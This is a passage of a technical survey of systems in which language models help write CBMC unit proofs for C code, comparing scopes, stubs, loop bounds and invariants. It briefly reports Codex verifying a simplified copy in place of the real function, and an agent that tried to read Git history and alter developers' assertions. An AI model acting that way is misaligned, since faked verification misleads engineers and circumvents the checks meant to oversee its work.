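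Li and colleagues ran several versions of the system on 200 warnings, 40 of which were real bugs. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values, the system dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had made a range too narrow. When the model had to give each relevant number the full range of its C type, the system dismissed one. With mechanical checks on the harness added, it dismissed none. When the model made the final decision, the system dismissed four real bugs, even with the full-range requirement and the checks in place.

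Most of the improvement came from restricting the form of the model's answer. With this restriction, the full system dismissed moderately fewer false alarms, 102 of 160 compared with 116 when the model chose the values. EVIDENT also has an advantage over AutoSOUP because the original warning lists the program points through which the suspect value passes, and the checks can test whether the harness still reaches them.

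### What AutoSOUP's mechanical checks can detect

AutoSOUP restricts the form of its first harness in much the same way. Numbers start unconstrained, pointers start out pointing to valid objects, and a program confirms that the model has added no other preconditions. Such a permissive harness produces many spurious counterexamples, so later steps have to add preconditions. From then on, AutoSOUP relies on the following checks.

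| Check | What it can detect | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The unit proof compiles | Missing headers, wrong macros, stubs with the wrong signature | Any bad choice written in valid C |
| It calls the entry point | A harness that verifies a copy of the function, or nothing | A correct call with unrealistic inputs |
| CBMC finishes within its limits | A scope or bound that is too large | A scope or bound that is too small |
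| Line coverage does not fall | An assumption or stub that blocks a path | An assumption that removes values but leaves every line reachable |
| The number of covered and verified properties does not fall | A change that removes checks or stops CBMC from reaching them | A property that CBMC checks for too few values |
| The change does what the task asked | A bound that leaves the block unreached, or an assumption that leaves the violation in place | A change that works for the wrong reason |

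The property check has to count covered properties as well as verified ones. CBMC reports a property in unreached code as verified because it finds no violation there, so a unit proof that reaches less code can appear to verify more properties.

With the stub in `process_record` and `MAX_COUNT` set to 10, CBMC reports the write to `dst[10]`, and AutoSOUP would prompt the model for an assumption that removes the violation. If the model proposed the contradictory `n < 1 && n > MAX_COUNT`, no execution would reach the loop, so coverage would fall and AutoSOUP would reject the assumption.

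The proposal `n <= 10` would also fail, because the violation would remain. Amusuo and colleagues make this mistake in their appendix, where they derive `ret <= 10` by hand for the original example. The loop runs while `i <= n`, so the limit should be 9.

The assumption `n == 0` would pass every check in the table. The loop body runs once, so CBMC reaches every line and tests every property, and the violation disappears. However, CBMC then covers only one of the ten safe writes. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the assumption weak, but the mechanical checks don't measure weakness. They also can't show whether `n <= 9`, the weakest assumption that works, is true of the program.

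### Which answers another model call judges

Amusuo and colleagues write that AutoSOUP validates every choice before using it. This is accurate only if validation includes the opinion of a model.

The most important question the model answers is whether the surrounding program respects an assumption. AutoSOUP uses a code indexer to find the relevant callers, or the real function behind a stub. A language model then reads that code, works out which conditions hold there and decides whether they imply the assumption. The published algorithm writes this step as a logical entailment, but a language model decides it, not a solver. For `process_record`, the whole result would depend on the model's decision about whether other code can store a 10 in `count`.

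A program can check only some of the model's answers about loop bounds. In the `vDHCPProcess` call, CBMC could confirm that the new bound reached the missing block. AutoSOUP also queries the model on whether more iterations could expose a memory error and, if so, how many. A program checks that the model changed the right loop, that CBMC finishes and that coverage does not drop, but not that the number is high enough. If the model labels a loop irrelevant, the unit proof does not change, so an acceptance check has nothing to examine.

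A second model call still has some value, because it examines callers that CBMC did not analyze. But it can repeat the misunderstanding that led to the assumption, especially if both calls use the same model. Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge that judging such assumptions automatically is still an open problem. Their unit proofs at least express the assumptions in ordinary C, so an engineer can read and challenge them.

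### Three other designs

| Design | What the model supplies | What gives the verdict | How it can miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-function-call (AutoSOUP) | One change to the unit proof at a time | CBMC | A model approves an assumption that is too strong |
| Coding agent (Codex) | The whole unit proof | CBMC, run on what the agent wrote | The agent verifies a simplified copy or excludes the faulty states |
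| Agents that configure the checker (BMC-Agent) | Contracts, checks, bounds, time limits and scope | A bounded model checker, followed by tests of its counterexamples | An agent leaves a check off or sets a bound too low |
| Model as judge (FM-Agent, NLForge) | Specifications and the reasoning about the code | Mainly the model | The model reasons incorrectly |

Amusuo and colleagues tried the coding-agent design as a baseline. They told OpenAI's Codex what a good unit proof should achieve, but not how to choose its scope, bounds or assumptions. Codex often failed to get the real component to compile or finish, and wrote a simpler copy to verify instead. Fewer than a third of its proofs met the basic requirements of compiling and verifying the intended function. CBMC's result for a copy is not evidence about the original, so AutoSOUP checks the entry point to prevent this substitution.

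BMC-Agent follows the principle "agents propose, solvers verify". A fixed algorithm orders its stages and ordinary code builds each harness, so it is closer to AutoSOUP than that principle suggests. Agents write function contracts in a small formal language, using conditions such as `valid_range(p, 0, 4)`, which means that four bytes starting at `p` are readable.

The main difference is how much a single answer from the model decides. BMC-Agent's configuration agent reads a function and chooses its loop bounds, its time limit, which optional checks to run and which callees to include. A fixed rule keeps certain small, simple callees in scope whatever the agent proposes, and BMC-Agent uses default settings if a proposal fails. But Sun and colleagues list no test of whether the agent turned on the right checks or set the bounds high enough.

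AutoSOUP gives the model no control over which properties CBMC checks. This seems safer, because a disabled check hid the division-by-zero error in FreeRTOS. Sun and colleagues give the model some control because running every check on every function would bury real violations in noise. They also guard against the crudest failure by treating a success with zero checked conditions as inconclusive.

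In the fourth design, the model does the checker's work. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) has a model write a plain-English specification for each function, based largely on what its callers require. The model then goes through the function block by block, writes down what must be true after each block, and reports a possible bug if the end result does not satisfy the specification. A solver helps only where the model can translate a condition into a precise formula.

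FM-Agent writes up to ten tests for each suspected bug and reports the bug only if a test triggers it. Real executions therefore support its bug reports, but no comparable check supports its conclusion that a function is correct. As evidence that models can reason about short pieces of code, Ding and colleagues report that Claude Code correctly predicted the result in 438 of 444 trials. Those trials used particular inputs, and predicting the result for particular inputs is easier than reasoning about all inputs.

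NLForge (Li and Song, 2026, *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*) uses a language model instead of a formal checker. The model summarises what each function allocates, frees and requires, starting with the functions that call no others, and then uses these summaries to judge whether the code is safe. On benchmarks with known answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 bugs and raised 354 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 165 and raised 230. Li and Song conclude that models cannot yet serve as sound verifiers on their own.

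### An agent that must justify its stubs

A coding agent can also write the whole harness under stricter supervision. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) describes such a system, which checks assertions that developers have already put in their code. They tried it on three historical assertion failures in the networking tool curl and the library libuv, and it exposed all three.

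The agent can read the project but can write only to a separate `verification/` directory, and it cannot see the project's Git history. Shanmuganathan and colleagues found these limits necessary because the agent had tried to look up earlier commits and to modify the developers' assertions.

At first, each stub can return any value of its type. CBMC then looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the system compiles the harness with the real functions and runs it on the same inputs. If the same assertion fails, the system reports a violation. Otherwise, the counterexample depended on something that only the stub can do, and the agent proposes a restriction on the stub.

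The restriction must pass a separate test before the agent may use it. A small program calls the real function with arbitrary arguments and asserts that the result obeys the restriction. If CBMC finds an argument for which the result violates the restriction, the agent has to propose a weaker one.

In the worked example, a function `toAdd` should turn any 16-bit number into one from 0 to 10. It flips the sign of negative numbers and limits the size of the result. The lowest 16-bit number, `SHRT_MIN`, has no positive counterpart, so it stays negative and the function returns −10. An assertion in the calling function then fails.

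The first stub allows any result, and CBMC produces a counterexample in which `toAdd(0)` returns −67. The real function never does this, so the agent limits the result to the range from −10 to 10. CBMC next has `toAdd(0)` return −4, and after another restriction, −10. The fourth stub allows −10 only for the one input that really produces it:

```c
short toAdd(short val) {
    short r = nondet_short();
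    __CPROVER_assume((r >= 0 && r <= 10)
                     || (val == SHRT_MIN && r == -10));
    return r;
}
```

CBMC now finds the counterexample with `SHRT_MIN`, and the replay confirms it. If the agent had assumed a result from 0 to 10, as the function's purpose suggests, CBMC would have missed the bug, but the test against the real `toAdd` would have rejected that assumption.

Unlike AutoSOUP, this method checks stubs formally instead of relying on a model's opinion. It needs the real function's source code, and CBMC must be able to finish the check. The agent may replace only functions from other files whose parameters and results are numbers.

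The system checks the harness's own inputs less thoroughly. The agent's instructions are to assume whatever real callers guarantee, and to keep inputs small enough for every loop to fit within its bound. The system checks these limits only by confirming that at least one execution reaches the end of the harness. This rules out a vacuous success, but the inputs could still be too narrow.

False alarms are also possible. Global variables start with arbitrary values, so even a replayed counterexample may begin in a state that the full program never enters. Shanmuganathan and colleagues leave this problem open.

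## Choosing which functions to verify

Every stub is a guess about the behaviour of a function that the project has already written. An engineer can avoid the guess by putting the real function in scope, so that CBMC analyses its body and checks each memory access in it. This makes the formula larger, and the function's own callees then need bodies or stubs too.

The number of added lines poorly predicts the extra running time. Kolyakov and colleagues found that proofs covering similar amounts of code differed in running time by up to four orders of magnitude.

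In their 2025 study, Amusuo and colleagues exposed three known defects by adding one more file to the scope, but for six other defects the extra file exhausted the server's memory.

However, a simple stub is often enough. Of the 113 function models in that study, 105 described only the return value, and 86 of those used only its type. This is the main argument for starting with a small scope and simple stubs, as AutoSOUP does.

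### How AutoSOUP widens the scope

AutoSOUP starts from a given entry point and adds code one layer of files at a time, as long as CBMC can still finish. Choosing entry points across a whole codebase is a separate problem, which *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) approaches by ranking functions by complexity and likely vulnerability.

| Step | What the program does | What the model supplies | What AutoSOUP tests |
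|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Puts the entry point's file in scope and sets every loop bound to 1 | The headers, include paths, macros and project settings that the file needs | The unit proof compiles |
| Build the inputs | Prescribes a form for each parameter type | A harness with arbitrary numbers, and pointers to valid objects with arbitrary contents | The harness calls the entry point and adds no other preconditions |
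| Stub outside calls | Lists the called functions that have no body, with their return types | A stub for each | The unit proof still compiles and calls the entry point |
| Trial run | Runs CBMC | Nothing | CBMC finishes within the time and memory limits |
| Widen | Finds the files that define the stubbed functions and adds them | Build settings for the new files, then stubs for the next layer of calls | The larger unit proof compiles and passes its own trial run |
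| Stop | Keeps the last scope that passed, once a trial fails, no files remain or the scope reaches a set depth | Nothing | Nothing further |

For `process_record`, the first scope is `record.c`, which also contains the real `handle_record`. A stub stands in for `get_record_count` and returns any `size_t`. If CBMC finishes, AutoSOUP looks up `get_record_count` in an index of the project, adds `count.c` and drops the stub. The real `get_record_count` calls no other functions, so AutoSOUP stops widening the scope.

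The model's work at this stage is mostly clerical, but such work delays people. In the 2025 study, missing headers and undefined symbols caused most delays in setting up a unit proof. Zephyr generates some of its headers during the build, so the researchers had to build a whole kernel to obtain them and then extract the compiler flags. Listing the missing functions doesn't require a model, because `goto-instrument`, a companion program to CBMC, has options that print the functions without a body and the call graph, according to Ubuntu's manual page.

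AutoSOUP works with whole files, so it expands the scope in coarse steps. It adds all the neighbouring files of a layer together, so one large file can keep the others out. If the entry point's own file exceeds the limits, the published algorithm returns no scope, even if a few functions from that file would have been manageable.

The trial run also sets every loop bound to 1, when the formula is at its smallest. AutoSOUP later raises some bounds but rejects any increase that takes CBMC past its limits, so a wide scope can use up the time and memory needed to unroll loops further. Amusuo and colleagues saw some sign of this in their tests. Adding the neighbouring files removed all three misses due to limited scope, but misses due to limited unrolling rose from one to three.

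CBMC does not cover much of the added code. With only the entry point's file in scope, the average component had 126 lines, of which CBMC covered 109. With the neighbouring files included, it had 419 lines, of which CBMC covered 147. Most of the uncovered lines were statements that the unit proof could not reach, inside functions that it could reach. These averages include only successful runs, so the two groups of components are not quite the same.

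### Contracts for the functions left out

BMC-Agent decides for each callee whether to include its body or replace it with a stub that follows a contract. A static rule includes the bodies of small callees that are local to the file and contain no loops, memory allocation, recursion or calls through function pointers. An agent reads the remaining bodies and includes those that a contract would describe too loosely. A typical case is a short function that returns one field of a structure. A stub for it might return any number, and CBMC would then report errors that depend on impossible values.

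If CBMC hits a resource limit, BMC-Agent may narrow its scope by replacing a function body it had included with a stub and trying again. AutoSOUP instead falls back to the previous layer.

A contract does more than AutoSOUP's first stubs because it also places a requirement on the caller. Sun and colleagues use the example of `read_u32`, which reads four bytes through a pointer without checking that they exist. In CBMC's notation, a stub based on its contract would look roughly like this:

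```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    __CPROVER_assert(__CPROVER_r_ok(p, 4), "four readable bytes");
    return nondet_uint32();
}
```

A function that parses packets checks that the number of items given in the header fits the packet's length, then calls `read_u32` once for each item. CBMC can test whether this check is sufficient by evaluating the assertion at every call, without analysing the body of `read_u32` again.

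The caller's clean verdict holds for the real program only if every call meets the contract's precondition, the real callee satisfies the contract and passes its own safety checks, and the stub allows every effect that the callee has on memory. If `read_u32` also advanced a global position counter, for example, the stub above would omit that update, and the omission would not show up in the caller's result.

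Contracts of this kind are common in unit proofs written by people. Verified contracts made up 49% of the function models that Kolyakov and colleagues found in CBMC projects.

### Letting the build or the call path set the scope

Both systems widen the scope downwards, from a function to its callees. EVIDENT, which checks warnings about kernel drivers, can also widen it upwards. A program lists the functions on a call path to the suspect line, and the model picks which one the harness calls. If the harness starts higher up the path, more of the driver's own validation code runs before the suspect line, and the harness needs fewer assumptions about the input. The real code comes from a single source file that Li and colleagues preprocess under the kernel's build configuration, so the model does not need to reconstruct the build settings.

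In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware*, Wildberger (2026) leaves the scope entirely to a program. Intel TDX isolates virtual machines from the computer that hosts them. An existing tool, HarnessForge, extracts the functions and definitions that the target depends on and puts them in one file. The model writes the harness and a configuration file, which names the target and the functions to run before and after it. Automating the extraction removes one source of error, but only two of the nine setups Wildberger tested produced tasks that a verifier could verify.

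### Errors that cross the edge of the scope

The cause of a memory error and the invalid access are often in different functions. If the access is in a callee outside the scope, as it was in the three defects from the 2025 study that needed an extra file, the stub that replaces the callee removes both the access and CBMC's checks on it, so CBMC reports no error. Coverage can still reach 100%, because it counts only lines in scope. CBMC also doesn't report a missing function, because the stub gives the function a body.

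These defects went undetected even though the researchers had chosen the entry points with hindsight. For each defect, they took the closest function that reached both the invalid access and the line where developers had fixed the defect. An engineer looking for unknown defects can't choose entry points this way.

Adding a file can also hide an error. In C, a global variable without an initial value starts at zero, and CBMC follows this rule by default. Once `count.c` is included, `get_record_count` returns `count`, but the code that sets `count` is in neither file. If the harness does not set it either, `n` is always 0 and the loop writes only to `dst[0]`. CBMC reports success with every line covered. The earlier stub, which could return any number, would have exposed the overflow. The harness therefore has to give `count` an arbitrary value before the call.

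### Function pointers and missing calls

C programs can store a function's address in a variable and call it later. Answering Nguyễn (2019) in *function pointer*, a thread on CBMC's support list, Martin Brain explained that CBMC scans the program for all functions that the pointer could refer to and replaces the call with a choice among them. *Goto programs*, a page of CBMC training material, has an example with two candidates, `alpha` and `beta`. The call becomes roughly this:

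```c
if (fp == alpha)
    alpha();
else if (fp == beta)
    beta();
else
    assert(0);      /* fp must be alpha or beta */
```

If the real target is in a file outside the scope, it is not among the candidates. CBMC can reveal this gap, because the check in the last branch fails whenever the harness lets `fp` hold any address. The check passes when the pointer can refer only to a known function, as in the output in Diffblue's *contracts function pointer predicates*. If pointer checks are off, CBMC reports nothing and does not follow any execution past the unmatched call. Coverage may then show that the lines after the call are not reached.

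Restricting a function pointer makes the gap in verification much harder to see. AutoSOUP uses a C parser to find calls through function pointers and limits them to stubs or chosen functions. This keeps the formula manageable and makes the check pass, but CBMC then doesn't examine any other functions the real program might call there.

Calls through function pointers also leave gaps in the project-wide call graph. When AutoSOUP widens the scope, a missing link can keep it from adding the relevant file. When it tests an assumption about the entry point's inputs, it may overlook a caller that breaks the assumption. Embedded systems often call interrupt handlers and callbacks only through pointers, so the graph may show no callers for them at all. The published algorithm tests the assumption against each caller it has found. If it has found none, it keeps the assumption without testing it, and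 neither CBMC nor coverage reveals this. Amusuo and colleagues suggest that engineers supply a more accurate call graph.

### Two functions with the same name

Operating systems often define the same function several times, such as once for each type of processor. AutoSOUP chooses the definition whose file path shares the longest prefix with the caller's path. For a caller in `net/tcp/input.c`, it would choose a definition in `net/ip/checksum.c` over one in `drivers/eth/checksum.c`.

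The build configuration determines which definition goes into the product, so this guess is sensible but can be wrong. If AutoSOUP picks the wrong definition, the unit proof can still compile, finish and reach full coverage. CBMC may then miss an error in the real function or report one that exists only in the other version, and its output would not reveal the mistake. A record of the files compiled in a real build would often show which definition is used, at least for that configuration.

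### Stubs that never return null

When a missing function returns a pointer, AutoSOUP's initial stub always returns a valid object. Amusuo and colleagues give a practical reason: invalid pointers add many states for the solver to consider. They also write that these stubs preserve every state the real function may return, which is wrong for any function that returns null on failure. Consider a lookup in another file:

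```c
struct session *s = find_session(id);   /* null if there is none */
s->last_seen = now;
```

The second line crashes when the session does not exist. With the stub, `s` is never null, so CBMC's pointer check passes and both lines count as covered.

Suppose the programmer had written `if (s == NULL) return -1;` between the two lines. CBMC could never reach that `return`, and the coverage report would show a gap. So coverage reveals the restriction only when the code checks for null. AutoSOUP might not repair the gap, because it looks for unreached blocks that contain memory-safety checks, and a bare `return` contains none. The causes it considers also don't include a stub that never fails.

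The same restriction applies to a project's own memory allocator. CBMC lets `malloc` fail, but if a wrapper around `malloc` is replaced by a stub that always returns an object, the program under verification never runs out of memory. People make this choice too. The return-value models in the 2025 study typically supplied valid pointers.

### Two FreeRTOS functions

FreeRTOS engineers wrote a unit proof for `prvCheckOptions`, which processes the optional fields of a TCP packet. Their proof covers only the 33 lines of the function itself. AutoSOUP, limited to the entry point's file, verified the function together with two callees, 107 lines in all.

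The callees have their own unit proofs. Each of these proofs assumes something about the callee's arguments, and someone has to confirm that the caller satisfies that assumption. If the proof of `prvCheckOptions` includes the callees instead, CBMC checks them on the arguments that `prvCheckOptions` passes.

Both proofs stub `uxIPHeaderSizePacket`, a function in another file that returns the size of a packet's IP header. AutoSOUP eventually produced a stub that, like the engineers' stub, reads the packet type and returns the matching size for IPv4 or IPv6. AutoSOUP and the engineers both had to work out behaviour that the real function already contains. A wider scope would have made that unnecessary but added another file to the proof.

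The gap is larger for `vDHCPProcess`, where AutoSOUP included 17 functions and 507 lines, compared with the 41 lines of the entry function in the engineers' proof. AutoSOUP's scope includes `vProcessHandleOption`, which handles options in messages from the network, so CBMC checks that code too. The larger scope also requires more work because it has eight loops to bound instead of two.

Neither case is typical. Across 20 FreeRTOS functions, AutoSOUP's scopes were smaller overall than the engineers'. AutoSOUP keeps every reachable function in the entry point's file and, at this setting, stubs every function outside that file. The engineers often stub functions in the same file but call real project functions to set up a realistic starting state. For example, their proof for `vDHCPProcess` calls the project's own functions to open and close a socket, while AutoSOUP had to infer that the socket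 would be valid.

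## Choosing how far to unroll each loop

AutoSOUP's scope for `vDHCPProcess` contains eight loops, and CBMC needs a bound on how many times it copies the body of each. A low bound can leave the iteration with the bug out of the formula. A high bound on every loop is safer but often takes too much computation. Seeker, a memory-safety verifier that Amusuo and colleagues compared with AutoSOUP, gives every loop a bound of 20, which is partly why it timed out on 23 of 57 components. AutoSOUP and BMC-Agent both have a language model choose bounds to suit the code.

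### How CBMC counts

CBMC can sometimes find a loop's limit without help. In `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)`, it works out the condition from constants and stops copying the loop body once the condition is false. When the number of passes depends on the input, CBMC may keep copying indefinitely, so the engineer has to set a bound.

To unroll a loop completely, CBMC needs a bound one higher than the number of times the loop's body runs. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains that a loop with the condition `i < 100` runs its body 100 times but tests the condition 101 times, so it needs a bound of 101. The CBMC training page *What is loop unwinding?* warns that the companion tool `goto-instrument` counts runs of the body instead. A bound copied from that tool to CBMC will therefore be one too low.

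In `process_record`, a bound of 10 is one too low to catch the error. The loop starts at `i = 0`, so it writes to `dst[10]` in the eleventh pass. CBMC copies the loop body as many times as the bound allows, so the bound must be at least 11 to include this write. Unrolling the loop completely can require a higher bound. If the stub returns at most `MAX_COUNT`, the loop makes up to `MAX_COUNT + 1` passes and needs a bound of `MAX_COUNT + 2`.

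| `MAX_COUNT` | `BOUND` | Positions written in the formula | Does CBMC report `dst[10]`? | Is the loop fully unrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 0 to 9 | No, the write cannot happen | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 0 to 9 | No, CBMC misses it | No |
| 10 | 11 | 0 to 10 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 12 | 0 to 10 | Yes | Yes |

If the stub can return any `size_t`, no bound is high enough to unroll the loop completely. When `n` is the largest possible value, `i <= n` is always true and the loop never ends.

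### What CBMC does at the bound

When unwinding assertions are off, CBMC inserts `assume(false)` after the last copy of the loop body, according to *CBMC Algorithm*, a page of course notes from DePaul University. This discards every execution that reaches the bound before finishing the loop, so CBMC would report success for the case in the second row of the table.

With unwinding assertions on, CBMC adds a check at that point that fails if any execution can reach it. When the check fails, CBMC names the loop, here `process_record.0`. With the same low bound, CBMC still misses the bad write, but the engineer now knows the result is incomplete. CBMC's training page tells users to always turn this check on.

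Another option, `--partial-loops`, lets an execution leave the loop at the bound and continue with the code after it. This helps when a very long loop comes before the code of interest. But CBMC may then print a trace that the real program cannot follow, because the loop stopped early. According to the CProver manual, an engineer can rule this out by also turning on unwinding assertions and checking that none fails in the trace.

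Often the only way to make an unwinding assertion pass is to restrict the input. CBMC's training page recommends a harness that assumes `length < LENGTH` and uses `LENGTH` as the bound. With `LENGTH` at 100, the loop runs at most 99 times and the assertion passes. The result then covers only buffers of up to 99 bytes, but this limit is at least written in the C code, where a reviewer can see and question it.

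### How AutoSOUP raises its bounds

AutoSOUP starts every loop at a low bound, which Amusuo and colleagues give as 1 when they describe the method and as 2 in their case studies. With a bound of 1, an execution that enters a loop cannot leave it through the loop's condition, so CBMC checks the code after the loop only for executions that skip the loop or break out of it. A bound of 2 also lets CBMC check that code after one complete pass through the loop.

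The published algorithm then works in two steps. In the first, AutoSOUP runs CBMC in coverage mode to find blocks that contain memory-safety checks but that no execution reaches. For each block, the language model classifies the cause as a low bound, a missing setting or an incomplete stub, and makes the matching repair. A repaired stub writes arbitrary values to the memory that the real function would change through its pointer arguments.

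This step set the bound for `vProcessHandleOption.1` to 6, which covers five passes and the final test of the loop condition. AutoSOUP had partly caused the gap by setting a bound on every loop. The condition compares an index with the constant 5, so CBMC might have found the limit on its own without a preset bound.

Coverage says little about loops whose bodies CBMC has already reached, since the error may lie in a later pass. The second step deals with these:

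```
for each loop that CBMC has not fully unrolled:
    P = memory checks that the loop can affect          (model)
    if P is not empty:
        n = smallest bound likely to violate one of P   (model)
        new bound = the larger of n and the old bound
        keep the new bound if the unit proof passes its tests
```

The prompt directs the model to the size of the memory region, the distance between successive accesses, any limits on the allocation and the loop's condition. For a simple loop the estimate is a short calculation. Suppose each pass writes the next *s* bytes of an object of *N* bytes. After *k* passes the loop has written *ks* bytes, so the first faulty pass is the smallest *k* for which *ks* > *N*:

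**k = ⌊N / s⌋ + 1**

For `process_record`, *N* is 10 and *s* is 1, so *k* is 11. If each pass wrote four bytes, the third pass would already be faulty, because it would write bytes 8 to 11. CBMC copies the loop body as many times as the bound specifies, so *k* is also the right bound.

If CBMC can't finish with the new bound, AutoSOUP reports that bound but keeps using the old one, so an engineer at least learns which loop needs more attention.

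Most loops never get a custom bound. Amusuo and colleagues measured an average of 0.9 custom bounds per unit proof after this stage. In `vDHCPProcess`, six of the eight loops stayed at a bound of 2. AutoSOUP set a bound of 6 for `vProcessHandleOption.1` and 7 for the loop inside `memcmp`, which compares six-byte network addresses and so makes up to six passes. The engineers set a bound of 4 for both loops in their proof.

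The largest difference is in `prvCheckOptions`, which has one loop over the options in a TCP packet. The engineers set its bound to 41, while AutoSOUP left it at 2. Amusuo and colleagues say AutoSOUP avoided unnecessary work, because no memory access in its scope depends on further passes through the loop. They could not tell why the engineers chose such a high bound.

The likely explanation is the size of the TCP options field, which holds up to 40 bytes. The shortest option takes one byte, so the loop can make 40 passes, and an unwinding assertion would fail at any bound below 41. AWS, which maintains FreeRTOS, runs its proofs with unwinding assertions enabled.

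The claim that later passes don't matter is also easier to accept for the engineers' proof than for AutoSOUP's. The engineers used a stub in place of the helper that reads each option, while AutoSOUP kept the real helper, which reads from a pointer that moves forward with every pass. Two passes may still be enough, because the first option can have almost any length and so move the pointer almost anywhere. But CBMC did not check this argument, so someone has to make it by reasoning about the code.

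### Why a clean verdict does not confirm the estimate

Let V(k) mean that some execution violates a memory check within its first *k* passes through the loop. With a bound of *n*, CBMC decides whether V(n) is true. A clean verdict covers the whole loop only if the following is true as well:

**if V(k) holds for some k, then V(n) holds**

The model estimates that unrolling the loop *n* times is enough to expose a violation if there is one. If CBMC finds a violation at *n*, the bound was high enough and nobody needs to trust the estimate. If CBMC finds none, either the loop is safe or *n* is too low, and neither CBMC's output nor AutoSOUP's acceptance checks show which.

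Low bounds caused some of the misses in AutoSOUP's evaluation. In others, the model found the bound needed to reach an overflow of one field of a structure, but CBMC does not report that kind of overflow.

AutoSOUP creates a further risk by choosing bounds while the inputs are still almost unrestricted and not revisiting the bounds after it adds assumptions. In the original AutoSOUP example, the harness allocates a buffer of arbitrary size. If the size is zero, the first write is invalid, so a bound of 1 already exposes a violation. AutoSOUP could then assume that the buffer has at least one byte. At a bound of 1, CBMC would find no further violations, and the formula would not include the overflow in the eleventh pass. Amusuo and colleagues give a bound of 11 for this loop, which suits the array that the real caller passes, but their algorithm doesn't require the model to look at the caller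 when estimating the bound.

An unwinding assertion would catch many of these mistakes. If the model correctly picks 11 for `process_record`, CBMC reports the out-of-bounds write to `dst[10]`, and AutoSOUP adds the assumption `n <= 9` if the surrounding code justifies it. The loop then makes at most ten passes, so a bound of 11 unrolls it completely and the assertion passes. If the model picks 6 instead, CBMC reports no bad write, so AutoSOUP doesn't add the assumption. The loop can still run past its bound, and the assertion fails.

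In a system that works this way, the check would also fail for every loop that the model had left at its starting bound because it judged the loop irrelevant, and someone would have to separate those failures from the important ones.

Amusuo and colleagues don't say whether AutoSOUP runs CBMC with unwinding assertions, and they don't list them among the checked properties. AutoSOUP does identify incompletely unrolled loops, because its second step starts from them. But the paper describes no rule that makes a unit proof fail if any loops are still incompletely unrolled at the end. The loop in `prvCheckOptions` would normally fail an unwinding assertion at a bound of 2, which suggests that the assertions were off or that AutoSOUP ignored the failure.

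Sun and colleagues don't mention unwinding assertions in their description of BMC-Agent either. Its default checker, CBMC 5.95.1, is older than the release that turned the assertions on by default, so they would be off unless BMC-Agent requests them. Sun and colleagues state that their "verified clean" verdict applies only within the chosen bound. They cite such verdicts for OpenSSL's decoders as positive evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the bounds, because following a decoder's loop for two bytes supports a much weaker verdict than following it for two hundred.

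### Loop invariants, which a checker can refute

Unrolling is not the only way to handle a loop. A checker can instead examine one pass that stands for all of them. For `process_record`, this could look as follows:

```c
size_t i = nondet_size_t();      /* the start of any pass */
__CPROVER_assume(i <= n);        /* the loop has not ended */
dst[i] = handle_record(i);
```

If `n` is at most 9, then so is `i`, and the write is always valid. One copy of the body replaces ten, and would still be enough for a buffer of a million bytes.

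Here the loop's condition alone provides the needed fact, but usually the checker also needs an invariant. If a loop wrote to `dst[j]` while counting `j` up from 0 and `k` down from `n`, its condition `k > 0` would not by itself put a bound on `j`. Adding the invariant `j + k == n` would, because together they imply that `j` is less than `n`.

A language model can supply the invariant. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024) added this method to ESBMC, another bounded model checker for C, in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*. GPT-3.5 Turbo-Instruct proposes invariants, and the theorem prover Vampire tries to prove that each one holds when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves it. For the second proof, every variable that the loop changes starts with an arbitrary value, so a proof for one pass covers every pass.

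ESBMC discards any invariant that Vampire cannot prove. It then replaces the loop with the remaining invariants and the fact that the loop's condition is now false. If no invariants remain, it gives up.

A false proposal therefore does no harm. If the model suggested `i <= 5` for the loop in `process_record`, with `n` at most 9, the second proof would fail, because an iteration that starts with `i = 5` ends with `i = 6`.

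A true loop invariant can still be too weak to prove an assertion. In one of their examples, a loop increases `a` and `b` together until `a` reaches 10, and the program then asserts that `b` is not 0. The invariant `true` is valid for any loop but does not constrain `b`, so ESBMC would allow `a = 10` with `b = 0` and report an error that cannot occur. A low unrolling bound has the opposite risk of hiding a real error.

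This version of ESBMC verified 101 of 133 programs with at least one of six configurations, though no single configuration verified more than 79. ESBMC's ordinary unrolling verified 16 of the 133. Each program had a single loop and at most 53 lines.

LaM4Inv, which Wu and colleagues built in the same year, also combines a language model with bounded model checking. It splits the language model's proposals into separate conditions, filters them with a model checker and forms an invariant from those that remain.

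Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quokka* that invariants proposed by newer models need less repair. Quokka takes one proposed invariant as it stands and sends two queries to a verifier at the same time. The first checks whether the invariant is true of the program, and the second checks whether the target property holds assuming the invariant. In their example, the target is `x != 700` and the invariant is that `x` leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The invariant implies the target because 700 is divisible by 7.

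Quokka combines the two answers by a fixed rule:

| Is the invariant true of the program? | Does the target hold under the invariant? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | Refuted | Refuted |
| Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Proved | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Refuted or inconclusive | Proved or inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The conclusion in the first row is safe because a violation found under an assumption is still a violation without it. Reaching "proved" requires proving the invariant first. A wrong invariant can waste time, but it can't produce a false proof if the verifier is sound.

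The same rule shows why a loop bound needs an unwinding assertion. Setting a bound of *n* amounts to assuming that the loop finishes within that bound. CBMC then checks whether the property holds under this assumption, which is Quokka's second question. The unwinding assertion covers the first question by checking that the loop does finish within the bound.

Most of the remaining trouble comes from models proposing invariants that don't help. On 866 programs averaging 52 lines, the verifier proved 710 of the invariants from GPT-5.2, the best of nine models. But these invariants let Quokka solve only 21 programs that the verifier could not solve alone with a limit of 60 seconds, and only one with a limit of 500 seconds. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases that ran out of time. The invariant was wrong in seven of them, and in 19 the model had repeated the assertion it was supposed to help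 prove.

Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConVer*, apply the idea to larger programs. A model proposes a contract for each function and, where bounded checking of a function isn't enough, a loop invariant. ESBMC then checks these proposals. One of their examples adds the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, with the invariant `sum == i * (i - 1) / 2`. It holds at the start, when both sides are 0. Each pass adds *i*, and

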